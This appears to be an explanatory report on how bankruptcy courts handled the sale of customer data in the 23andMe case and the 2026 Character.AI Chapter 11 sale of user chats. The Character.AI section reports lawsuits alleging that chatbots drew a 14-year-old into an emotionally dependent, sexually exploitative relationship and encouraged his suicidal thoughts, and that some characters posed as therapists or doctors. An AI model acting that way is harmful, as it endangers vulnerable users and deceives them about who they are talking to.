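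The states' last argument relied on 23andMe's own statements to customers. Its privacy page said it would not share their genetic data with "employers, insurance companies, or public databases" without explicit consent. That promise did not obviously cover a buyer such as Regeneron, which was none of these. The states also argued that the older policy still applied to anyone who had joined before 8 June 2022, and summarised it as "no sale without the customer's explicit consent". Their summary left out the words "for research purposes", and their argument did not address the clause on sales of the business, which had been in the policy since 2007.

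In their separate objection to the sale, the states attacked the draft contracts for describing the deal as only a change in ownership, not a "sale, transfer or disclosure" of customer data. They wrote that painting a horse and calling it a zebra does not stop it from being a horse. They accepted that a real change in ownership was possible, a concession that became important within a week. If a buyer bought 23andMe's shares, the company would keep its data and there would arguably be no transfer. But the company would also keep its liability for the 2023 breach, which the states presumed the bidders wanted to avoid.

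Texas sued separately. It relied on its own statute, which gives people a property right in their DNA samples and test results.

### What the ombudsman found

Richards filed a report of more than 200 pages on 11 June. He could not "conclude with certainty" that a sale would be consistent with 23andMe's privacy policies, which he took to include the promises on the company's web pages as well as its formal privacy statement. Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), a law firm's critical summary, quotes his view that it was "highly unlikely" that a typical customer understood what the statement allowed in a bankruptcy. 23andMe had updated the statement 22 times since 2007, and many customers logged in so seldom that they might never have seen the changes.

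Richards could not rule out that the sale would break the law if the buyer did not first obtain customers' consent. He considered the state genetic privacy statutes the most relevant, and thought the FTC Act and state laws against deceptive practices might also apply. States' general privacy laws were less of a problem because they tend to have exceptions for bankruptcy sales.

Richards mainly recommended that 23andMe obtain "separate, affirmative consent" from each customer before the transfer, even if the law did not require it. Alternatively, the buyer could take control of the data but not use any customer's until that customer agreed. His third choice, which he regarded as much less protective, was to notify all customers and remind them that they could delete their data. He also proposed barring the buyer from using data against customers' best interests, letting relatives delete a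 dead person's data, and requiring the buyer to close accounts after years of inactivity.

He also wanted the buyer to resist police requests for data. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2025) at Harvard Law School, 23andMe had said since 2015 that it had never given customer information to law enforcement.

Loeb & Loeb thought the report read like "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". The firm complained that Richards never considered whether a buyer that took over the whole business and kept its promises would act consistently with the policy. This is a fair criticism of his reading of the policy, since customers had little reason to expect a sale in bankruptcy to be worse for them than a merger. It is weaker against his reading of the genetic privacy statutes, which can require consent to a transfer whatever a company's policy permits. Even Loeb & Loeb accepted that these statutes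 might have required consent if the company had sold itself a year earlier.

### A sale in two steps

On 14 June, the day after TTAM won the final round, 23andMe chose a different structure for the deal. TTAM's contract had included it as an option since May. Instead of selling its assets directly to TTAM, 23andMe would sell them in two steps:

1. It would create a subsidiary, which the parties called Newco, and transfer the business and all its data to Newco in exchange for a promissory note.
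2. It would sell its ownership of Newco to TTAM.

The data would move only once, from 23andMe to its subsidiary Newco, and would stay there when TTAM bought Newco. The court would approve both steps "free and clear", so TTAM would also avoid the old company's liabilities. The states had said that a change in ownership without a transfer would leave the business responsible for the breach. The new structure was designed to give TTAM the advantages of a share purchase without that responsibility.

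A third option was to complete the deal through a Chapter 11 plan. TTAM would then own the reorganised 23andMe, and no data would move to another company, not even a subsidiary. The company estimated that preparing a plan would cost it $20 million or more.

Walsh held the sale hearing on 18 and 20 June. By the end, only California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah were still actively opposing the sale. Kentucky and Utah had been among the 28 plaintiffs in the joint lawsuit. The other 26, including Missouri and Oregon, had settled their objections or said they would not actively oppose the sale, although they could still object if Regeneron became the buyer. They had won some of what they demanded in their objection. For example, TTAM agreed to obey privacy laws from which nonprofits are exempt.

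TTAM made the highest bid for 23andMe, but Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, announced that the state had helped stop 23andMe from auctioning off genetic data "to the highest bidder", according to Sun Times News' *Attorney General Bailey secures privacy protections in sale of 23andMe*.

### State law applied to the sale

Walsh approved the sale on 27 June, but he first rejected the company's broadest argument. 23andMe and TTAM contended that section 363(b)(1) overrides state privacy law whenever a sale is consistent with the debtor's own policy. They reasoned that the phrase "applicable nonbankruptcy law" appears only in the part of the section about sales that breach a policy.

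No court seems to have decided this question before. Walsh read the section as an extra restriction on some debtors, not as permission to ignore other laws. He observed that under 23andMe's theory, a debtor with a partly restrictive policy could disregard state law, while a debtor with no policy would have to obey it. He also cited a 2005 House committee report stating that the new provision "does not preempt applicable nonbankruptcy law". He gave the example of a state law that forbids a streaming service to disclose what its subscribers watch. Under 23andMe's theory, a bankrupt service with a loose enough privacy policy could sell their viewing histories anyway.

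This part of the ruling helped the states because it means a business continuity clause does not by itself make a sale lawful, but the rest went against them.

Walsh read section 363(b)(1) literally and held that the privacy policy that counts is the formal one in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy, regardless of what customers saw when they joined or what the company's other web pages promised. He acknowledged Bradley's warning that this rule would encourage companies to change their policies just before filing. But state law would still apply, so he thought such a change would usually mean only that the case had no ombudsman, and a judge could order one anyway. Under this reading, 23andMe may not have needed an ombudsman.

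Walsh added that looking at the older versions would have made no difference. A sale of the company's assets is the same transaction in or out of bankruptcy, he reasoned, so adding the word "bankruptcy" in 2022 had not materially reduced customers' rights.

### Why the transfer did not need consent

The case then depended on the genetic privacy statutes of the five remaining states. All five require a testing company to get a customer's separate express consent when it transfers or discloses their genetic data. Four cover transfers to any "person", and California's covers transfers to a "third party". Both sides seem to have accepted that, where these laws apply, a customer's agreement at sign-up is not enough.

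Walsh found no disclosure, because the same employees would have access to the data before and after the sale. He did find a transfer in the first step, since 23andMe would give up its interest in the data to Newco. But he concluded that a wholly owned subsidiary was not a "person" or "third party" for the purposes of this deal.

The statutes do not state this exception explicitly, but Walsh inferred it because reading them literally would produce absurd results. A new laboratory employee is also a "person", so a literal reading would require a company to ask millions of customers for consent before hiring one. He also imagined a company that moves its Californian customers' data into a subsidiary to buy better encryption for them. He wrote that requiring consent for every such move would prevent a company from changing the structure it had when the law took effect, and might leave customers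 less safe.

He limited the exception to transfers that keep the business going or improve it without harming customers. The exception would not protect a company that moved genetic data to an affiliate that markets drugs.

The second step was easier because none of the statutes prevents anyone from buying a testing company, and Newco would own the data both before and after TTAM bought it. Walsh suspected that legislatures had chosen not to restrict changes of ownership so that young companies could raise money.

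The states urged Judge Walsh to treat the two steps as one. "Everyone knows that this is a sale of DNA to a third party," California's lawyer, Bernard Eskandari, told the court in July, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Walsh answered that comparing the start of the deal with its end could not settle whether it was legal. A direct sale, the two-step sale and a Chapter 11 plan would all leave TTAM in control of the business, and at least the Chapter 11 plan would be lawful without anyone's consent.

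That is a good reply to the charge that the company was evading the law, but the reasoning about subsidiaries is more doubtful. In Walsh's examples, the company that customers had chosen still controls their data after the move, whereas 23andMe created Newco to be sold. According to a filing hosted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, customers who trusted 23andMe had not agreed to trust TTAM, and under California's statute consent "cannot be inferred from inaction". Walsh's exception fitted this sale largely because the buyer was familiar. It would have been harder to apply to Regeneron, and he did not rule on whether Regeneron could have bought the data.

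### The Texas property right

Texas had the clearest basis for the states' property theory. Under its statute, an individual "has a property right in" their sample and test results and keeps "exclusive control" over them. Walsh gave two reasons why this did not block the sale. First, 23andMe was selling only its own interest, so Texans would still own whatever they had owned before TTAM took over the samples. Second, the statute protects a right to *exercise* control, and a person who does nothing is not exercising it. Customers could do so by deleting their accounts before or after the closing.

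The second reason turns a right to be asked for consent into a right to object to disclosure. Walsh defended this reading by citing another section of the same statute, which specifies when a company needs separate consent and makes an exception for vendors. That section would be pointless if the property right already banned every disclosure without consent.

No court ruled on the broader claim that people everywhere own their genetic data under the common law. The states dropped their lawsuit on 30 July, according to Mealey's *After 23andMe's Bankruptcy Sale, States Drop Suit Over Genetic Data Ownership* (2025).

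### Consent as a condition of the sale

Richards had recommended opt-in consent even if no law required it. Walsh agreed that this would protect customers well but declined to order it because he thought the sale would change too little for them. TTAM might also have refused to close at the agreed price, since Wojcicki had testified that the customers in California and Texas alone represented about three years' growth.

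His other reason was that even if he required consent, 23andMe would probably never have asked for it. The company could instead switch to a Chapter 11 plan, which needed no consent but would cost the estate perhaps $20 million and would not include TTAM's extra privacy commitments. Much of that loss would fall on people the states were trying to protect, because the main creditors were customers whose data the hackers had taken.

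Walsh worried less about the alternatives than about customers who could not use their right to leave because they had lost their passwords, ignored their email or died. He counted this against the sale, but he did not adopt Richards's proposals for dead customers' data, saying that the parties had given him too little evidence. He also declined to require TTAM to act in customers' best interests, because no institution existed to define or enforce such a duty. He suggested that Richards take the idea to Congress and the state legislatures.

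In May 2025, Senators John Cornyn, Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Don't Sell My DNA Act, which would add genetic information to the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information and require customers' consent to its sale. The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the 23andMe sale on 10 June. In a letter in the U.S. Senate record, law professors warned of gaps in existing protection and noted that state genetic data laws generally cover only companies that sell tests directly to consumers.

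### What TTAM promised, and how many customers left

TTAM accepted several conditions that went beyond 23andMe's existing policy:

- Customers could delete their accounts and data, or withdraw from research, in perpetuity.
- TTAM would adopt the privacy policy that 23andMe had when it filed. It would obey privacy laws even where they exempt nonprofits, share no personal information with insurance companies, and accept limits on any future merger, bankruptcy or sale.
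- Current customers would get an email at least two days before closing about TTAM's privacy practices and their right to delete their data.
- Within 90 days of closing, TTAM would set up an independent privacy advisory board.
- Customers would get two years of identity theft monitoring.

23andMe had also begun notifying all current and former customers of the possible sale on 11 June. Many had already left by then, and in total about 1.9 million people, roughly 13% of customers, deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing. By comparison, no more than 1.8% of customers opted out in the four cases for which Bradley found figures.

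Publicity probably explains much of the difference. Attorneys general had issued alerts explaining how to delete the data, and news stories carried advice to do it at once. Customers who deleted their accounts also lost the service they had paid for. Even so, about 13 million people stayed, and it is impossible to know how many of them had decided to.

### The failed appeals

Walsh delayed the closing until 7 July to give the states time to seek a longer pause. Under section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code, an appeal generally cannot undo a sale to a good-faith buyer once it has closed, so a state that wants to stop the sale has to win a stay before it closes.

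California asked three courts for a stay and lost each time. On 7 July Judge Walsh refused, saying that the appeal would probably fail on standing alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Judge Denies California Bid to Pause State Data Transfer* (2025). Standing requires whoever appeals to have been harmed by the decision. Three days later District Judge Matthew Schelp agreed that California probably lacked standing, and also found that the state had failed to show a breach of its genetic privacy law (Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*). The Eighth Circuit federal appeals court then denied an emergency stay, and the sale closed that month.

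In August, California withdrew its Eighth Circuit appeal, which concerned only the refusal of a stay. *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* (California Attorney General's Office, May 2026) described a separate challenge to the sale as still pending. Because the sale has closed, even a victory might not return the data.

### The breach claims and TTAM's record

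The old company, renamed Chrome Holding, kept the sale money and the claims over the 2023 breach. By July 2026 Walsh had authorised payments of $46.75 million to customers for the breach, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026). The same month he ruled that California could not seek money from Chrome over the breach, although it could still seek other remedies.

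The other states that had filed claims over the breach settled. They and other government claimants, 42 in all, had sought at least $100 billion and agreed to accept $18 million, according to a court motion by the Plan Administration Trust (2026), which is winding up the old company. The settlement does not release claims against TTAM, which now calls itself the 23andMe Research Institute.

There is little public evidence about whether the institute has kept its promises. According to GRC Report's *23andMe Agrees to $18 Million Settlement Over 2023 Genetic Data Breach*, the attorneys general said when they announced the settlement that the conditions of the 2025 sale largely matched what they would have sought from 23andMe directly. The Record's *23andMe reaches $18 million settlement with states for massive breach* presented risk assessments and a special board as new requirements, but they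 closely resemble the conditions of the sale, and the trust's summary of the settlement terms includes no such duties for the institute. No attorney general appears to have accused the institute of breaking its commitments, and no regulator seems to have published an audit showing that it has kept them.

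## Character.AI files for bankruptcy: the first dispute over its data, October to mid-November 2026

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Disney, the first bidder, did not want the data of Character.AI's users. For the next five weeks, the states and the US Trustee sought protections for that data without knowing who, if anyone, would buy it.

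### The service and its users

Character.AI lets people hold long conversations with AI characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, and that users can design a character with its own personality and publish it for others to talk to. Many characters imitate celebrities or come from fiction and children's cartoons. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) notes that others could present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors. Users talked to the characters about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The company holds the text of these chats and of audio calls, along with names, email addresses, birth dates, locations, photos and payment details.

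The US Trustee said Character.AI had about 12 million monthly active users worldwide, who spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, while the states put the monthly figure at more than 20 million. The states also cited company records, quoted in a lawsuit by Kentucky, that showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The two monthly figures may come from different dates or ways of counting. The number of accounts matters more for a sale of data, because a company can keep the chats of someone who stopped using the service years ago.

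More than 2.1 million of those US accounts had a declared age under 18. The real number of children is probably higher. The states say Character.AI had no adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025, so a child who typed in an earlier birth year would appear in its records as an adult.

### Lawsuits and the limit on minors' chats

A wrongful death lawsuit in 2024 alleged that a Character.AI chatbot drew a 14-year-old boy into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began investigating the company. By October 2026, at least seven families had sued over suicides or mental health damage that they blamed on the chatbots, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

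In autumn 2025 the company announced that by 25 November it would identify users under 18 and stop them from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). The states, however, later told the bankruptcy court that the restriction reached only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that it left out a feature called Stories, and that a buyer could drop it at any time.

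Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the case as the first chatbot harm suit by a state. Kentucky accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language model, which means training the model further on information that users had already given the company for another purpose. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the state also accuses the company of hiding how it collected children's data and failing to obtain parental consent. If Kentucky is right, the company later put up for sale some information that it should not have collected or used.

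### Why the company filed

Character.AI's executives held talks with possible buyers and bankers in 2025 as costs rose (PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*). The company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

The company told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to generate enough cash to continue in its present form (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)). The regulatory engagement included talks with the states, before the filing, about safety and privacy terms. Those talks failed, and the states took the same demands to the bankruptcy court.

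### Disney's licence, and everything else

Disney had earlier demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters, calling the chatbots "in some cases" sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office quoted this criticism in its complaint. By August 2026 the two companies were negotiating, and on 18 September they signed a binding term sheet and an agreement that let Disney hire Character.AI's employees.

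Disney was paying mainly for the staff. It budgeted $180 million for them and $20 million for the bankrupt company's assets, and 66 of the 86 employees left for Disney, according to *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026).

Disney would pay the $20 million for a perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain claims belonging to the company. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could still sell or license the same technology to someone else. The deal did not include the app, the brand, or users' data and conversations.

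Character.AI offered other bidders whatever Disney did not want. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company was seeking to sell, license or dispose of "all or substantially all of its assets", free and clear, and could name additional stalking horse bidders for the assets Disney left. Jones (2026) pointed out in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the assets on offer included AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations. If nobody wanted to run the platform, it would shut down.

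Splitting the assets made the data a larger part of what remained. General Wireless had wanted RadioShack's name for stores it already owned, and TTAM bought a working business with its staff and laboratory services. A buyer of the rest of Character.AI would get an app whose staff had shrunk by three-quarters. The chat histories and models would probably account for much of the value, which gave the states more reason to ask what a buyer planned to do with them.

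### The states' nine conditions

On 14 October, two days after the company filed, 39 states and the District of Columbia gave the court a 28-page notice of what they expected from any sale. They gave a warning and reserved their rights, but did not yet object to anything. They said they were acting early because of the sensitivity of the conversations, the number of minors involved and "the speed at which bankruptcy cases progress" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The company's first timetable put the sale hearing on 24 November, six weeks after the filing.

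One lawyer at the National Association of Attorneys General signed the notice for 36 of the 40 jurisdictions, which helps explain how so many could respond within two days.

The states set nine conditions for a sale:

1. The buyer must check users' ages by more than the birth date they enter.
2. It must restrict minors' open-ended chats.
3. It must remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers.
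4. It must have safeguards for users in crisis.
5. It must run a privacy programme.
6. It must let users opt out of advertising for their whole account, so that they need not repeat the choice on each device.
7. It must not train or fine-tune models on chat content "beyond the uses to which consumers and parents validly consented".
8. All users must have a chance to delete their data before any sale.
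9. The buyer must not mislead people about the product's safety or about whether its characters are human.

Most of these are rules for running a chatbot service. They would matter a great deal to a buyer who kept the app open, but a buyer who took only the chat histories could ignore the rules on crisis safeguards and fake therapists. The limit on training would still restrict that buyer, as would the right to delete, because users would exercise it before the buyer received anything.

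The states did not ask for opt-in consent to the sale, although that had been their central demand in the 23andMe case. A right to delete is weaker than opt-in consent because it protects only people who hear about the sale, remember their account and act in time. About 13% of 23andMe's customers deleted their accounts amid heavy publicity. Character.AI's users may include many children who opened accounts without telling their parents.

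The condition on training relies on consent, but "validly" is open to dispute. A company might argue that users agreed to training when they accepted its terms, and a state might answer that a 13-year-old's agreement was not valid.

### The objection to the auction rules

On 23 October, 31 of the states and the District of Columbia formally objected to the proposed bidding rules, mainly because of their effect on the price of Disney's licence. The rules would require any rival to bid at least $21.7 million. But Disney had already paid $5.5 million that the company would keep whoever won, so a Disney win would bring in only $14.5 million more. Even after the company paid Disney a $700,000 fee for losing, creditors would be better off with any rival bid above about $15.2 million. The states argued that the rules shut out every offer between that figure and $21.7 million.

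They also asked Shannon not to use an order about bidding to endorse the legal releases the company had granted to Disney and its own former chief executive before the bankruptcy.

These arguments had little to do with chat histories, since Disney was not buying any. The states addressed user data more directly on 29 October, when they adopted the US Trustee's separate objection in full. Rijo (2026) reported in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* that the states complained the company had not made clear whether it meant to sell the whole platform as well as the licence. They wanted an ombudsman wherever the property for sale might contain personal or sensitive information. By then eight more states and Florida had joined the opposition to the bidding rules, so 40 states and the District of Columbia opposed them.

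### The US Trustee and the "ambiguous" privacy policy

The US Trustee's objection, dated 27 October, was the first full argument in the case for appointing an ombudsman. The US Trustee accepted that Disney's bid did not appear to include personal information. But Character.AI was offering all its assets, and the US Trustee argued that the court could not approve any sale of customer data without an ombudsman.

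The dispute was over one clause in the privacy policy dated 1 July 2026. Under the heading "Business Transfers", the company told users it "may disclose certain information" in connection with a merger, a sale of company assets, a financing or an acquisition, or while negotiating or closing one. The US Trustee called this wording "ambiguous" because it mentions disclosing personal information but not selling or transferring it, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026).

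The distinction has some substance, because a company might disclose data to a bidder who wants to inspect it before making an offer, without handing it over permanently. But the clause also covers the closing of a sale, when a buyer receives what it has bought, so it is natural to read it as allowing a transfer. The phrase "certain information" is harder to defend, because a user could not tell from it whether the company meant an email address or two years of conversations.

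Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, read the policy much as the company did. She told Smalley that the company had reserved the right to disclose user data in a sale, whether or not users expected this, and concluded that the policy should not be their only protection. She thought a buyer should at least have to get users' opt-in consent before receiving their data.

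Section 363(b)(1) restricts a sale only when the policy prohibits transfers, so it may not apply even if the clause is ambiguous. The US Trustee also relied on the chatbots' assurances to users that their conversations were confidential, but Walsh's decision in the 23andMe case counts against treating such statements as part of the policy. Shannon, sitting in Delaware, does not have to follow that ruling.

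### The change on 1 July

The US Trustee also noted that the company had last updated its policy on 1 July 2026, while it was "apparently actively seeking to sell its assets". The US Trustee asked the company to put the earlier versions on record and to show whether each one disclosed that users' information might be transferred in a sale or reorganisation. It also asked the company to explain how it had told users about the changes and whether it had given them enough notice.

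The available evidence suggests that Character.AI's policy already let it sell customers' data, and that the company did not add this permission shortly before filing for bankruptcy, which would have invited suspicion. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest of reports on the case, describes a version dated 27 August 2025 that the Internet Archive saved in June 2026. That version also let the company disclose "certain information" in connection with a merger, an asset sale or an acquisition. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, logged one added sentence, three removed and six modified on 1 July. The service also picks up text from the website's menus and buttons, so its count does not show whether the company changed the transfer clause.

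The older versions may matter more than the July change. The 21.6 million US accounts that Kentucky counted all existed by March 2025, five months before the company issued the August version. If those users joined under stricter terms, the states could argue that the company changed the terms afterwards, which the FTC has treated as unfair or deceptive.

Under Walsh's approach, those versions would not affect whether the Bankruptcy Code requires an ombudsman. The states could still use them as evidence that a sale would break consumer protection law.

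### The company's reply

Character.AI answered the same day. It argued that the law did not require an ombudsman because the policy in effect when it filed permitted the sale. 23andMe had first argued the same. Character.AI also pointed out that Disney was not buying personally identifiable information, and told the court that it did not have the money for a substantially longer process.

But it was willing to consent to an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances" and was already negotiating with the US Trustee.

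The company offered two narrow assurances about its use of data. It said it did not share chat content for advertising, which leaves open whether it used chats for advertising itself. It also said users in the UK and the European Union could opt out of having their data used to train models, but this did not help Americans. When it announced the bankruptcy, it had told users that their data "continues to be protected under our Privacy Policy", the same policy it was now citing as permission to sell the data.

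### How the case got an ombudsman

Accounts of the ombudsman's appointment seem to contradict each other. At the hearing on 30 October, Shannon did not require an ombudsman but "strongly encourage[d]" the company to consider one, according to the legal news service MLex, as quoted in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he also indicated he would overrule the objections from the states and the US Trustee. But on 18 November Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, announced that the court had ordered an ombudsman appointed and that the US Trustee had selected Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

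Both accounts can be true if Shannon issued the order after the hearing. The objections he had said he would overrule concerned the auction rules, so overruling them did not prevent him from ordering an ombudsman to review a later sale.

The date Shannon signed the order is unclear, as is what changed after 30 October. Most likely the company took his advice and agreed. It had already said that it might, and continuing to resist was risky. The Bankruptcy Code requires at least seven days between an ombudsman's appointment and the hearing, so if Shannon had decided at the sale hearing that he needed one after all, he would have had to impose a delay that the company said it could not afford.

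Several attorneys general took credit for the appointment. Oregon attributed the order to urging by Rayfield and the other states, and Alaska's acting attorney general, Cori Mills, also credited the coalition, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The US Trustee deserves at least as much credit. On 14 October the states reserved the right to ask for an ombudsman, but the US Trustee made the detailed case two weeks later, and the states then supported it.

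Oregon described Thomson's job as reviewing any sale that included users' accounts, chats or other sensitive details, and any sale of the platform's operations or AI assets. That scope is broader than the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information, which does not mention conversations or AI models. Thomson could therefore review the sale of chat histories without the parties first arguing over whether they fit the definition, and she could also advise on the sale of the models.

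She had little time because the sale hearing was then set for 3 December, 15 days after Oregon's announcement. By comparison, Richards had about five weeks to write his report on 23andMe.

### What the 4 November order left open

Shannon entered the order on bidding rules on 4 November. It confirmed Disney as the stalking horse bidder for the licence, with the $700,000 fee that the states had opposed. The states did win some time, as the company moved the deadline for bids to 24 November, the auction to 1 December and the sale hearing to 3 and 4 December. The company also dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. Only Florida still objected to the final draft.

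The order did not settle who would buy the platform and the user data, or what the buyer would have to promise. It allowed the company to name another stalking horse bidder until 14 November, and that bidder would get the position without a hearing if nobody objected by the evening of 18 November. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) later reported a bid for the platform and the data from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC.

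On 5 November the company filed a 48-page form contract for these other buyers. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the contract left the price and the list of assets blank and included none of the states' nine conditions. It also had no terms on how a buyer must handle users' data and conversations. Shannon could still add such terms to the order approving a sale, so their absence does not prove that the company meant to refuse them. In the RadioShack case, the states got their protections through a settlement and a sale order after the auction had produced a winner.

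Another part of the form contract could have weakened the states' position. Objections and investigations by attorneys general would not count as a "material adverse effect", the contract's test for a serious problem on the company's side, so a buyer who signed would find it harder to back out merely because the states objected. But the contract had an exit date of 17 December, so the states could still threaten a deal by delaying it.

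The timetable also made it difficult to object to a sale of the chats. General objections were due by 4 p.m. on 18 November, the day Oregon announced Thomson's selection and six days before bids were due. After the auction, the parties could raise only certain new points, such as complaints about how the company ran the auction. They could object to the winner only if that bidder had not already been a stalking horse. Unless the company agreed to extend the deadline, anyone worried about the data had to object before the auction produced a buyer and before Thomson had time to advise the court.

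## The November objection and the auction

Character.AI chose a bidder for its platform and user data on 14 November, the last day the court's bidding rules allowed. The bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a Delaware company formed the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities.

### What Smirks and Pangs would get

The bid covered everything Disney had left out. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's notice to the court listed the app, the website, the brand, nine patents and all the AI models with their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The notice also listed users' account information and chats, advertising and analytics data, and the accounts Character.AI uses to earn money from other companies' ads.

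The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, wrote to Judge Shannon that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026). The asset list gives this warning some support, because one buyer would receive both the conversations and the means of selling ads aimed at the people who had them. Character.AI had said it did not share chat content for advertising, but that statement described its own practice and did not bind a buyer. No evidence has emerged that Smirks and Pangs plans to use the chats this way.

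The buyer would also receive records of users' consents, advertising opt-outs, and age checks. A responsible owner would need these records to respect users' choices.

If another bidder had won, Smirks and Pangs would have collected a break-up fee of $350,000, or 3.5% of its cash offer, the same rate as Disney's $700,000 fee on $20 million.

### The signed contract

The two sides signed and filed their contract on 16 November. It set a $1 million deposit and a 31 December deadline to close the sale. Anyone objecting to the choice of bidder had until 9 p.m. on 18 November, which left about two days to read the 60-page agreement.

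The form contract that Character.AI offered bidders on 5 November had no terms on how a buyer must treat users' data. The signed version has more about users, but most of it protects the buyer. The deal depends on a court order that lets the chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). That phrase would cover users and, presumably, the parents of child users.

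A contract between two companies cannot cancel a legal duty to ask users for consent, so the buyer wants a judge to rule that no such duty blocks the sale. If Shannon decided that users had to agree first, Smirks and Pangs could presumably withdraw. In the 23andMe case, Walsh had to guess whether TTAM would still complete the purchase if he required consent. Here the buyer has made the ruling a written condition of the purchase, although it could still waive that condition.

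The order must also find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing. Buyers in section 363 sales routinely ask to take assets free of old claims, and few would pay much for Character.AI if its pending lawsuits came with it. But a family who blamed the app for a conversation in 2024 could then seek money only from the bankruptcy estate, even though the buyer might own the record of that conversation and the model that produced it. The clause would not protect the buyer from claims over what its characters told users after closing.

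Character.AI made representations (statements of fact in the contract) to the buyer about users' consents, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. These expire at closing. They protect the buyer, who can refuse to close if one is false. Users could not have enforced them even if they had lasted longer. A bankrupt seller often cannot honor its representations for long, because it is about to pay out its money and shut down.

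The more serious gap is that Smirks and Pangs made no privacy or safety promises in the contract. The court's order also may not impose obligations that the buyer has not accepted. RadioShack's buyer did not agree to follow the old privacy policy until mediation. The states could still get such a promise from this buyer, but they would need its cooperation or a judge willing to risk losing it.

### The hidden backer

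In its notice, the company said that Smirks and Pangs had no connection to Character.AI apart from the deal, but it did not name the owner. On 19 November the company asked the court to let it keep the name of the bidder's financial sponsor confidential. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company called the name "commercially sensitive" and argued that disclosure could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI.

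Investors have reasons to hide their plans from rivals during an auction, but the qualified-buyer test that goes back to Toysmart depends on who the buyer is. Nobody can apply it to a day-old company with a secret owner. The states also could not have checked whether the sponsor had other businesses that might want the chats.

Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder on 24 November, on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Character.AI named Octave Advisors, an investment firm in New York. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bidder belongs to Octave Fund I, a venture fund that the firm manages. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa) also identifies the fund.

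The name came out four days after the states filed their objection, on the day rival bids were due. It does not settle whether Smirks and Pangs is a qualified buyer. General Wireless also had a hedge fund behind it, but it had been running RadioShack's stores for weeks by the time Frejka, the ombudsman, approved of it. Smirks and Pangs had no business when it bid, and would enter Character.AI's line of business only by buying the company.

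### The objection of 20 November

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale on 20 November. The deadline for objecting to the bidder had passed two days earlier, so the company had presumably given them more time. Giella's list of these states includes California, Kentucky, Tennessee and Utah, four of the five that opposed the 23andMe sale to the end. It does not include the fifth, Texas, which also led the objection in the RadioShack case.

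Many of the same states objected separately to Disney's licence. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, reported that this coalition included at least 42 states and the District of Columbia. The two filings are easy to confuse because the coalitions are similar in size, but Disney is not buying any user data, so defeating its licence would still leave the chats for sale.

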